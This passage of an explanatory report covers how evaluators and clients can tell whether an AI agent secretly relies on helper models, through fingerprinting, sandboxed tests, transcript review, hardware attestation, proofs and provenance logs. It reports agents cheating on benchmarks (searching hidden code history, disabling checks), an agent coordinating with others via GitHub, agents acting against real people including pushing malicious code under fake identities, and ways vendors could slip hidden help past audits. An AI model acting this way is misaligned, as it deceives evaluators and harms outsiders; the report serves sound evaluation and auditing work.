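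Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, try to identify a model from how it recovers from errors. They ask an agent to copy awkward strings of characters into a tool that rejects malformed commands, then record its attempted corrections. This method identified the right model out of six in 96.0% of trials, compared with 29.6% for a classifier based on writing style. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 made the same initial mistakes, but the smaller one tended to get stuck repeating minor changes. The six models were all fairly old and ran in a single scaffold, so the result may not hold as well for current ones.

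The timing of an agent's actions can also help identify its model. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded the clicks, scrolls and pauses of 14 models browsing Wikipedia and Amazon, and trained a classifier that relied mainly on the pauses. Its scores for individual models ranged from 45.4% to 96.1% on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken identifications, with the highest score for Seed-2.0-Lite. When they removed Seed-2.0-Lite from the training data and tested whether the classifier would recognise it as unfamiliar, the classifier did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks. A classifier can therefore mistake even an easily recognised model for another if it wasn't trained on that model.

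Encrypted traffic still reveals the size and timing of its data packets. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that these can distinguish the models behind a cloud service. But the timing for a single model also varies with the type of question, so an auditor has to compare traffic from similar questions.

Cost is a less developed clue. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) lists the cost of running several older agents on a set of programming tasks. In the same scaffold, Claude 3 Opus cost 20 cents per step and Claude 4 less than 2 cents. A bill that doesn't fit the named model would be a reason to check which model was used. But Oderinwale uses the figures to compare efficiency, not to identify models. Cost can also vary with the scaffold; Claude 3.5 cost about three times as much per task in one scaffold as in another.

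### How much of the fingerprint belongs to the scaffold?

The scaffold affects an agent's actions about as much as the model does. Oderinwale trained a classifier that attributed 85.7% of records to the right agent, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Oderinwale then measured how much the agents' habits differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The same model in two scaffolds differed by 0.533, slightly more than different generations of one model family typically did (0.518). A distilled student and its teacher differed by only 0.250.

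When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their classifier on one browsing scaffold and tested it on another, its accuracy fell almost to chance. Training on both scaffolds restored most of the accuracy, but auditors can do that only if they know which scaffold the agent uses and have access to it. Vendors that run agents on their own servers may disclose neither the scaffold nor the agents' actions, leaving the client with only the finished work.

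These studies also test agents that run on one model at a time. Wang and colleagues leave agents that send different steps to different models for future work, but this case matters most for undisclosed delegation. A helper may contribute a single idea in a run of fifty steps, while the agent's own model chooses the rest. In the payments company's trial, all 100 runs could carry the fingerprint of the agent's own model, because that model opened the files, ran the tests and submitted the fixes, including the 30 that another model had worked out.

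## How can a test isolate what an agent can do unaided?

The most direct way to find out what an agent can do unaided is to test it where it can't reach a helper. The test also has to block access to ready-made answers, because an agent that downloads a finished solution gets credit for someone else's work, just as one that calls another model does.

### Setting up the test

The evaluator runs the agent in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computer environment, and blocks every network connection except those on a short list. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes agents that could reach only two machines, one that ran the model and one that tested their answers. The list has to be short because an outside service that runs code can pass the agent's requests on to other machines. In one AISI test, a model ran code on an external service to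 try to get into AISI's testing systems.

The test has to leave the agent connected to its model, and a vendor that runs the model on its own servers can add a helper there, beyond the evaluator's control. Anthropic's advisor tool makes the handover inside a single request, so an evaluator could block all of Haiku's other connections and still be measuring Haiku with Opus. For a closed model, the test excludes only the helpers that the agent calls itself, and the evaluator has to rely on the provider's usage records to identify any others.

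The evaluator also removes any passwords and access keys that the agent doesn't need. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max could call GPT-4o mini because the researchers had given it a key for scoring. Evaluators can avoid giving the agent such a key by checking answers outside the sandbox after the run, as Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues did in *Every Model Cheats* (2026).

The sandbox should contain no other models and as little else as possible. The vulnerability study left out the software needed to build the target program, so that agents couldn't try their answers on a private copy. But the files for one task happened to include a finished build, and the agents used it in 27 of 36 runs.

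*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models on 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large open-source projects. Gui blocked the network and removed all later versions of the code, including traces that version-control software keeps after a deletion. Nearly every model still looked for the published fix. When an honest attempt stalled, models searched the project's history, then the version-control system's internal storage, and in some cases the whole disk.

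Evaluators also need to keep simultaneous runs apart. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes early runs without a sandbox in which agents came across other runs and began interacting with them. Later runs placed each agent in its own sandbox. A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when AISI gave agents open internet access for a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. Even if those agents all ran on the same model, their results no longer measured what a single run could achieve.

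The tasks should be new, because a model may remember the fix for a well-known bug from its training. Gui counts such recall as honest work, since the knowledge is in the model, but it won't help with a client's unpublished bugs. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses some unpublished tests to evaluate AI models, including PortBench, in which an agent rewrites a program in a different programming language. The Chinese developer Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

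Finally, the evaluator keeps complete logs. Gui's logs include every message, tool call and result, and whether the scaffold allowed or refused each action. Someone also needs to watch the logs during the test. AISI discovered its agents' activity on GitHub only because its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and it is now building monitoring that can block actions during a test.

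### When the scaffold supplies the answer

Blocking the network does not stop help that enters the sandbox with the agent. In *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Stein, Brown and colleagues found a scaffold that inserted solution code into the agent's context. A model can then pass by copying that code, without searching or calling another model, so its score is weak evidence that it could have written the code itself.

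Zhang and colleagues mention a related problem in their comparison of scaffolds on τ-bench. One of the benchmark's official scaffolds shows the model worked examples before it starts, and another research team reported that some of these examples overlap with the test questions.

An evaluator can search the model's starting context for distinctive lines from the reference solution. The evaluator can also write a scaffold and run every model in it, as Gui did. This removes any answers hidden in the vendor's scaffold, but it also removes the vendor's legitimate engineering, so the result describes the model and not the product.

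### Running the published weights

If a model's weights are public, the evaluator can run the model privately, which prevents the provider from adding a helper. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers it controlled instead of using Z.ai's endpoint. It chose the compressed version that Z.ai appears to serve to customers, then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that it had set up the model correctly. Small differences in set-up can affect scores. The model scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

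The evaluator can then run the same tasks through the provider's endpoint in the same scaffold. A much higher score would suggest a hidden helper, while a lower score can have a harmless cause, such as poor settings. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, poor settings caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. Moonshot published a set of tests for checking other companies' Kimi endpoints, but the reference scores come from its own endpoint. A match therefore shows that another company's service resembles Moonshot's, but it doesn't show that Moonshot's service runs only Kimi.

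Private copies of the largest models are expensive to run. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, note that the smallest recommended set-up for Kimi K2 with long inputs needs 16 graphics processors. They also warn that a provider could recognise test requests and send only those to the genuine model. Tests are harder to recognise when they use new tasks that look like ordinary work.

The comparison should include long tasks as well as short questions. Wu and colleagues compared hosted versions of DeepSeek with a trusted reference and found little detectable connection between the differences they measured and scores on science questions. But hosted versions that occasionally deviated sharply tended to do worse on Terminal-Bench, a set of longer command-line tasks.

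### What can 50 isolated tasks show?

Suppose an agent has a 70% record, and an evaluator gives it 50 comparable tasks in isolation. If the record reflects its own ability, it should solve about 35. If its unaided rate is 40% and a helper supplied the rest, it should solve about 20. For *n* tasks and a success rate of *p*, the standard deviation of the number solved is

√(*np*(1 − *p*))

On a 50-task test, the standard deviation of the number of tasks solved is 3.2 for an agent with a 70% success rate and 3.5 for one with a 40% success rate. About 95% of the time, the first will solve between 29 and 41 tasks and the second between 13 and 27. If the evaluator accepts the record when the agent solves at least 28, the test will wrongly reject a 70% agent about 1% of the time and wrongly accept a 40% agent about 2% of the time.

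Less help is harder to detect. An agent that solves 60% of tasks unaided should solve about 30 of 50 in isolation, but an agent that solves 70% unaided will solve 30 or fewer about 8% of the time. To tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction, the evaluator would need about 240 tasks.

The original record has a sampling error too. If the 70% comes from only 100 tasks, the score on 50 isolated tasks would have to differ from it by about 16 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

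### Other reasons for a drop

If the agent solves only 21 of the 50 tasks, chance is an unlikely explanation. The agent may have lost a helper, but it may also have lost useful tools. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents used the internet most often to install software packages, and that agents on hacking tasks also consulted documentation. CAISI decided to run coding tests fully offline, but to let agents in hacking tests install packages and visit approved sites.

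The agent may also have looked up answers when it earned its record. NIST's *Background* describes an experiment in which Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, blocked their access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. The models' performance fell by about 15%.

The new tasks could also be harder, or the evaluator's scaffold could be less suitable. CAISI's own scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffold and the amount of text that models are allowed to process.

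The evaluator can estimate the effect of the changed conditions by giving both sets of tasks to a second agent that certainly works alone, such as an open model on a private machine. Suppose this agent scores 65% on the old tasks with normal access and 55% on the new ones in isolation. The changed conditions then probably explain about 10 points of the audited agent's 28-point fall, from 70% to 42%, leaving 18 points unexplained. This estimate assumes that both agents depend equally on the tools they lost.

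The evaluator can also restore access in stages, first to software packages, then to documentation, then to other models. If the score recovers only when the agent can reach other models, and the logs show that it called them, the loss of their help is by far the best explanation for the earlier drop.

### How much did each part contribute?

An evaluator who knows which helper an agent uses can measure how much the helper adds by running the same tasks with and without it. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents in particle physics, keeps the task, model, provider and scaffold fixed when measuring what a tool adds. It treats the provider as a separate factor because two providers may configure or route the same advertised model differently.

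Such a comparison can easily include other changes. For example, Anthropic gave Sonnet special instructions only in the version of its BrowseComp test where Sonnet had an advisor.

Using the same tasks in both conditions reduces the effect of chance. Kouremetis and colleagues found that a model's result on a task changed 18.9% of the time when they reran the task with a different prompt, even if the model cheated in neither run. At that rate, two runs on the same 50 tasks would usually differ by no more than about 6 successes. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks, its results on two different sets of 50 could easily differ by 9 successes.

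A better result with a helper may also come simply from a second attempt. To check this, the evaluator can use a copy of the agent's own model as the helper. In this invented example, each set-up gets the same 100 tasks:

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 40 |
| Agent with a copy of its own model | 48 |
| Agent with a stronger helper | 70 |
| Stronger helper alone | 75 |

The stronger helper raises the agent's score by 30 points, while a copy of the agent's own model raises it by 8, so about 22 points come from the helper's greater ability. The helper also scores higher alone than with the agent, so the agent's involvement may save money but doesn't improve the results.

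Evaluators can also vary how much help they give an agent. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents part of the record of an earlier successful run. One or two correct steps were enough to improve the results on routine work such as building a prediction model, but on problems such as identifying an unknown chemical, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

To separate a model's contribution from its scaffold's, the evaluator runs each model in each scaffold. Suppose the true success rates are:

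| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 80% |

A leaderboard that lists only A in scaffold Y and B in scaffold X will show both at 60%, although B scores 20 points higher than A in either scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes a similar problem across benchmarks. If every benchmark has its own scaffold, evaluators can't separate the scaffold's overall effect from the effect of using it on that benchmark, so they have to use at least some scaffolds on several benchmarks.

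Real results are seldom as tidy as this table. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one scaffold tripled the gap between Sonnet and Haiku, so no single number could describe how much better Sonnet was. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that adding one helper, a search subagent, to an otherwise identical set-up reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. To separate all three effects, an evaluator has to test each combination of model and scaffold with and without the helper.

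### Reading the transcripts

Even a carefully sealed test can have a loophole, so evaluators also need to read transcripts of what the agents did. CAISI had too many for people to read, so it used language models. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three reviewer models receive each transcript with the intended solution, the score, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and identifies the relevant messages. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every apparent case of successful cheating.

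Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report how often an agent succeeded by cheating:

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Finding answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (attacks on known security flaws) | Crashing the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

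These are minimum rates, because the reviewers may have missed some cases. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. The transcripts come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

Kouremetis and colleagues found far more cheating when they gave 22 newer models 23 Cybench tasks and a web search tool. When no instruction forbade cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without signs of cheating. The researchers counted more kinds of behaviour as cheating than CAISI did, including searches that may not have found an answer, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

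The 26.1% doesn't measure unaided ability either, because a model that looks up an answer might have been able to work it out. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8 tasks without cheating when nothing discouraged it from cheating, but 20 when the instructions prohibited it. An evaluator who finds outside help in a transcript should therefore repeat the task in isolation before counting the task as a failure.

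Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that their automated reviewer missed some signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searched for suspicious commands. When the program and the reviewer disagreed, the reviewer reconsidered the case, and a person examined any that remained unresolved. Evaluators could adapt this method to detect undisclosed delegation by searching for connections to model endpoints and downloads of model weights. They would also need a separate category for the use of helper models, because the cheating that CAISI describes involves leaked answers and faulty scoring.

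CAISI recommends that evaluators review transcripts, close loopholes and state the rules clearly in the prompt, and that benchmark developers specify what agents may access. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that they did not allow it.

Clear rules help, but they don't replace isolation. In Kouremetis and colleagues' experiment, the strictest warning reduced the share of tasks with attempted cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating, and cases of agents searching the test system for answers rose from 15 to 20.

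### Which score should an evaluator report?

Buyers of the payments agent need its isolated score if they will run it on a closed network, and its score with the helper if they will leave it connected. Reporting only one score would mislead some buyers.

An assessment of dangerous capabilities needs a third number, the most the agent could achieve with any help a user could realistically provide, because an attacker has no reason to keep the agent isolated. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any agent that completes at least half of a set of simulated cyberattacks. An agent that completes 40% in isolation would fall below that threshold, but it would complete 94% if it could send every attack it failed to a helper that completes 90% of those.

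Evaluators therefore sometimes remove restrictions. CAISI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.5 and two Claude models with some of their developers' safeguards switched off. AISI allowed internet access in its July test for similar reasons, but agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. Evaluators could more safely measure what an agent can do with help by putting strong helper models inside the closed network, where the agent can call them but cannot reach anyone outside.

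Evaluators also need to compare the highest score with the helper's score when working alone. If the helper completes 93% of the attacks without the agent, the agent adds almost nothing to the danger, and restricting it would do little good while the helper remained available.

For each score, the evaluator should name the model version, scaffold, tools, permitted connections and helper models, and give the number of tasks and the margin of error. For the payments agent, the evaluator could report "60 of 100 with no outside connections, and 90 of 100 with access to the named helper". Customers could then find the score that applies to them, whether or not they allow the helper.

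## Can logs, signatures and attestation prove who did the work?

An isolated test shows what an agent did during the test. A client who receives a bug fix on an ordinary working day may want evidence about that particular fix. The vendor could try to prove three things:

1. The named model ran.
2. It produced this fix from this input.
3. Nothing else contributed.

Current methods can provide strong evidence that the named model ran and that it wrote the fix. But an agent that had help could also have done both, so only proof that nothing else contributed would rule out undisclosed delegation. This is the hardest of the three claims to prove, because the vendor has to show that something did not happen.

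### Did the named model run?

The easiest evidence to produce is a *signed receipt*. The provider writes a statement such as "Kimi K2.5 answered request 417" and signs it with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the provider issued the statement and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not prove that the statement is true, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the receipt comes from the party the client suspects. A false receipt could still be useful later as evidence for a court or regulator.

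The digital credentials that agents carry have a similar limit. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources on how to identify agents. The most mature system they found, SPIFFE, issues short-lived certificates to programs running in data centres. It first checks details such as the *hash* of the program's software package. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. But the certificate identifies the program, not the model whose outputs the program uses. Under Google's A2A protocol, agents can publish a signed "Agent Card" that lists their skills and operator. The operator writes the card, and no third party confirms which model the agent uses.

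A *trusted execution environment* provides better evidence, because the signature comes from the hardware. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter while a program runs. Cai and colleagues explain how a provider could run a language model in one:

1. **Measure the software.** When the protected machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the operating system's core and its start-up settings. A start-up program then checks the disk that holds the inference program (the software that runs the model), and the inference program checks the hash of the model's weights. Protection has to cover both the main processor and the graphics processor that does most of the calculation.
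2. **Sign a statement.** The inference program creates a pair of keys inside the protected area. The processor signs an *attestation report* that contains the measurements and is tied to the program's public key. The processor's own signing key traces back to its manufacturer.
3. **Check the statement.** The client verifies the manufacturer's signature and compares the measurements with those of the published software. The client then connects using the public key from the report, which prevents the provider from answering with a different machine.

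The inference program has to be open source for this to work, but the weights can stay secret. Anyone can compute the correct hash for an open model, while customers of a closed model can check only that the same name always goes with the same hash. That is still useful if an evaluator has tested the model with that hash. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, says a main benefit of such methods is that an auditor could tell whether the model now running is the one that third parties evaluated.

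Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows down Llama-3-8B on a single H100 graphics processor:

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Unprotected | Protected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |

The last row matters most to a commercial provider, which serves many customers at once and charges by the token. But the experiment used a small model on one processor. The largest models run on many processors that constantly exchange data, and protecting those exchanges could slow them down more. The experiment also measured only speed, not whether someone could forge a report.

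Clients who rely on attestation have to trust the hardware maker instead of the provider. Song's list of what they must trust includes the maker's master keys, its built-in software and the absence of accidental leaks. Attestation also works only on processors designed for it, which excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

Attestation is vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they intercepted data on its way to a server's memory, extracted Intel attestation keys and forged reports. Nvidia treats physical attacks as outside the scope of its protection, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. That may be acceptable to a company that rents a server from a reputable data centre and fears outside hackers,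 but it is a more serious gap when the client suspects the provider, because the provider often has physical access to the server.

### Did it produce this output from this input?

Attestation can also link an answer to its input if the measured program signs the answer together with a hash of the input. Other methods establish this link without special hardware.

The simplest check is to run the model again and compare the results, but exact comparison fails because rounding differs between machines. *TOPLOC*, published in 2025, describes a method in which the provider records compact hashes of the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. These hashes are designed to tolerate small rounding differences. A checker recomputes the activations from the same input and compares them with the recorded hashes. In the paper's experiments, the method detected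 every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of graphics processor.

That is far better than the statistical audits of text described earlier, which often miss a compressed copy of the right model. But the checker needs the weights and the complete input, including any hidden instructions, and Song notes that a customer of a closed model never has these. An independent auditor could run the check under a confidentiality agreement, but customers would have to trust the auditor.

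A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to share the weights. It lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret parts. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each answer, the provider then produces a proof that

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *s*)

where *W* is the committed weights, *x* the input, *s* the random seed that settles the model's word choices, and *y* the output. *F* is the calculation that the model performs. The client can check the proof without having *W* or repeating the calculation.

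Such proofs used to be practical only for small models. noze mentions a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core. Two systems published in late 2026 handle much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one that can prove the work of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. Anthropic released the other, FlashProve, on 2 November. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) names model substitution by a routing service as one of the problems it could solve.

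In the table below, the figures for zkGPT, Sable and FlashProve come from Solberg. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured GPT-2 Large with a system called DeepProve, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM.

| System | Model | Amount proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | One run | About 22 s on a CPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 s on 32 CPU threads |
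| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run | 388 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one graphics processor |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s on one graphics processor |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401B, 16B used per token) | Blocks of 1,024 tokens, 24 at a time | About 111 tokens per second on one H100 |

The systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, as well as the random choices and the decision to stop. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only the single token that follows each block and does not check random choices. FlashProve hides the weights, but about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal them, so Sable is suited to open models. Sable's proofs are also large, at 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, compared with about 19 MB per request for FlashProve.

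Proving an answer still takes much more computation than producing it. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the original calculation and uses 6.4 cents' worth of processor time for a 4,096-token request. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

Proofs take longer for agents because agents work with long inputs. Sable needed 253 seconds for four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens, but 398 seconds for one sequence of the same total length. Most of the extra time goes to *attention*, the part of the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model one layer at a time, also found that attention was the bottleneck. At 398 seconds per step, proving a 50-step task would take one processor about five and a half hours.

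### Which version of the model does a proof cover?

Sable and FlashProve convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and prove that calculation, not the one providers normally run. They do this because the proofs need a calculation with one correct result, and ordinary inference uses rounded decimal numbers whose exact values depend on the hardware. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. The converted versions of two Qwen3 models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

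A provider has to serve the converted version, or the proof will describe a model that did not write the answer. Evaluators also have to test that version, because a track record measured on the original would again belong to a slightly different system from the one customers receive.

Song proposes leaving the provider's normal software alone and checking random samples of its work. If a fraction *σ* of the calculation is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks find a fault is

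1 − (1 − *σ*)^*k*

If half of the work were wrong, ten checks would find a fault 99.9% of the time. Song's default is 105 checks in each of three groups, because a dishonest provider could secretly make a huge number of attempts and publish only one that passed.

By default, the method's detection guarantee applies only when at least half of the calculation or half of the generated tokens are wrong. Song acknowledges that a provider could substitute just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. A helper could therefore write 700 tokens of a 1,500-token answer without reaching the threshold, and even short advice can be decisive. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the total number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

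Sampling methods similarly take less computation than a full proof but give a weaker guarantee for each answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, a provider commits to all the model's intermediate values, then reveals only those along a few paths through it. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4.

Song's method can also accept an answer that a cheap model drafted, as long as the named model would have chosen every token under its published rules. Such an answer is still fair evidence of what the named model can do, because that model would have written the same answer from the same input.

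### Which other systems took part?

To find out about helpers, a client needs a *provenance record*, a log of which systems contributed to a result, in what order and on whose authority. A useful entry records the system that acted, its task, the permission it acted under, the time, and hashes of what it received and returned. The entry also includes the hash of the previous entry, and the responsible party signs the new entry.

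Including the previous entry's hash in each log entry makes tampering visible. If someone deletes the third of five entries, the fourth no longer matches the entry before it. However, a vendor that writes and signs every entry could rebuild the whole log. The client can guard against this by keeping a copy of the latest hash, or by requiring helpers' providers to sign their own entries.

Ordinary logs are not enough to prove who did the work, even if they record every action correctly. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) gives an example in which one agent carries out two jobs at the same time. Its log contains six actions in a file store, a chat service and a company wiki. An investigator could divide the actions between the two jobs by the software's internal tracking labels, or put all the file-store actions in one job and the rest in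 the other. Both divisions fit the log. Mishra and Sharad prove that the problem is general, because nothing in a standard log ties an action to the job that authorised it.

They conclude that software has to record which job an action belongs to when the action happens. They propose a gateway that intercepts an agent's tool calls and labels each one with its delegation. When an agent passes work to another agent, the gateway records the new delegation and its parent, so an investigator can retrieve everything done under the original request. All tools use the same few verbs, such as "read", "share" and "invoke", so the tools can be compared.

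Even if a job number were added to existing logs, a log with no record of delegation would not show whether the agent worked alone or the logging failed. A client can treat a missing entry as evidence that no call took place only if they know that the log covered every possible call.

### Why permission systems stop after one step

Permission systems seem like a good source of such records because an agent often needs permission to use another service. The most common is OAuth, a standard that lets an app read someone's calendar, for example. Once the user agrees, a server issues an *access token*, a digital pass that specifies what the app may do. A newer kind of token identifies both the user and the agent acting for them, so the calendar service can tell them apart.

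This works for one step of delegation. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a developer who asks a coding agent to do a job that includes filing a ticket. The coding agent hands that part to a ticketing agent, which needs a token showing the developer's consent, the coding agent's request and the limits on each. OAuth can represent this only by nesting several tokens, whose contents are fixed once issued.

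Each step should also narrow the permission. An agent that may edit proposals but not budgets could let a helper edit one proposal, but should not be able to give the helper access to budgets. Otsuka and colleagues say this is hard to check automatically because no widely used pass carries a verifiable history of the whole chain, and different services describe permissions in different terms. They conclude that no deployed protocol can prove, at the third or fourth step, which person authorised which agent to take a particular action.

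Many companies don't yet have reliable records of which agent sent a request. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations used shared keys for their agents, and only 24.4% had full visibility of communication between agents. When several agents share a key, the receiving service cannot identify which of them sent a request.

Even a complete permission history would not show who deserves credit. It can show that a helper was allowed to read a repository, but not whether the helper found the decisive fix or contributed nothing.

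### Is a chain only as good as its weakest member?

Once a record lists every agent in a chain, someone has to decide how far to trust the chain as a whole. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes certifying it only to the level of its weakest member:

chain level = min(level of agent 1, level of agent 2, …, level of agent *m*)

An agent may hand over a task only to a recipient certified for it, and the delegating agent accepts liability and records the handover in its own audit trail. A chain of three agents certified at levels 4, 3 and 1 may do only level-1 work. Each certificate is tied to a hash of the agent's design and weights, so an agent has to be tested again after a change of model.

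The weakest-member rule makes sense for Baxi's levels, which measure how reliably an agent respects limits and resists manipulation, because one careless agent in a chain can leak data however careful the others are. It would be a poor measure of competence, because helpers can make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, Haiku can do much better with advice from Opus, but the rule would still give the pair Haiku's level.

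The rule also depends on a complete record. If the level-1 agent is missing from the record, the chain appears to qualify for level 3. Baxi proves that agents cannot gain a higher level by routing work among themselves, but assumes that the certifier knows which agents are in the chain.

### A valid record with a call missing

Suppose the payments company asks agent A to fix bug 417 and allows it to consult model B. A asks B one question and uses the answer. With good records, the company receives this chain:

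| Entry | Signed by | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | A may fix bug 417 and may consult B, but no other model |
| 2 | A's vendor | Under entry 1, A sent question *q* to B |
| 3 | B's provider | In reply to entry 2, B received *q* and returned answer *r* |
| 4 | A's protected hardware | Following entry 3, A's model received input *x*, which contains *r*, and returned fix *y* |

The company checks every signature and confirms that each entry contains the hash of the one before. It also compares the question A's vendor says it sent with the one B's provider says it received. If everything matches, the company knows that B helped and can read what B contributed.

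Now suppose A consults model C, which the company has not permitted, through a connection that the log does not cover. A's scaffold adds C's answer to the input of A's model as if it were an ordinary working note. The company receives a shorter chain:

| Entry | Signed by | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | A may fix bug 417 and may consult B, but no other model |
| 2 | A's protected hardware | Under entry 1, A's model received input *x′* and returned fix *y* |

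Both entries are true and both signatures are valid. A zero-knowledge proof would also pass, because A's model did produce *y* from *x′*, even though *x′* already contained C's solution. The company cannot detect this from a hash of *x′*, and if it reads the full input, it finds only a helpful note that A's model could have written earlier.

The same gap exists at every step of an agent's work. After step *t*, the scaffold builds the next input by adding two things to the previous one:

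*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *y*ₜ + *o*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is what the model wrote and *o*ₜ is what came back from outside, such as a file, a test result or a web page. A proof for each step establishes the origin of every *y*ₜ but not the origin of any *o*ₜ. Song's system also does not verify what outside tools return, and it covers text from another model only if that model has its own commitment.

The gap is much smaller when a client asks a single question and the agent uses no tools. The client wrote the input, so it can check the input's hash against the one in the proof. The vendor must also fix in advance any standing instructions it adds.

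Even then, a helper could contribute without writing anything. Suppose A's model answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time. The vendor generates ten answers and asks a stronger model to pick the best. At least one of the ten is correct 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), so a helper that always recognises a correct answer would raise the success rate to 97%. The vendor could supply a valid proof for the answer it submits without disclosing the other nine.

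Song's system does not protect against a provider that keeps changing its own contribution to the random seed until it gets an answer it likes. Sable addresses this by computing the seed from a number that the client supplies. The same input then gives only one valid answer, so the provider gains nothing by trying again.

### Controlling what reaches the agent

To show that nothing else contributed, the vendor has to account for everything that entered the agent. It could run the scaffold and the model together inside protected hardware and include the list of permitted connections in the measured software. The attestation report would then show that the program accepts data only from those addresses. Everyday work would have the same kind of network restrictions as an isolated test.

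Another way is to send all the agent's traffic through a gateway like the one Mishra and Sharad propose. The client or a third party should run it, and every other route has to be blocked. Otherwise, the gateway records only the calls the agent chooses to send through it.

If the payments company runs the agent on its own network, it can block and record connections itself, without a hardware report. It needs attestation when the vendor runs the agent, because the vendor controls both the network and the logs. It also needs some evidence about the model's endpoint if the model runs elsewhere.

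Several routes for hidden help remain even with good control of the network:

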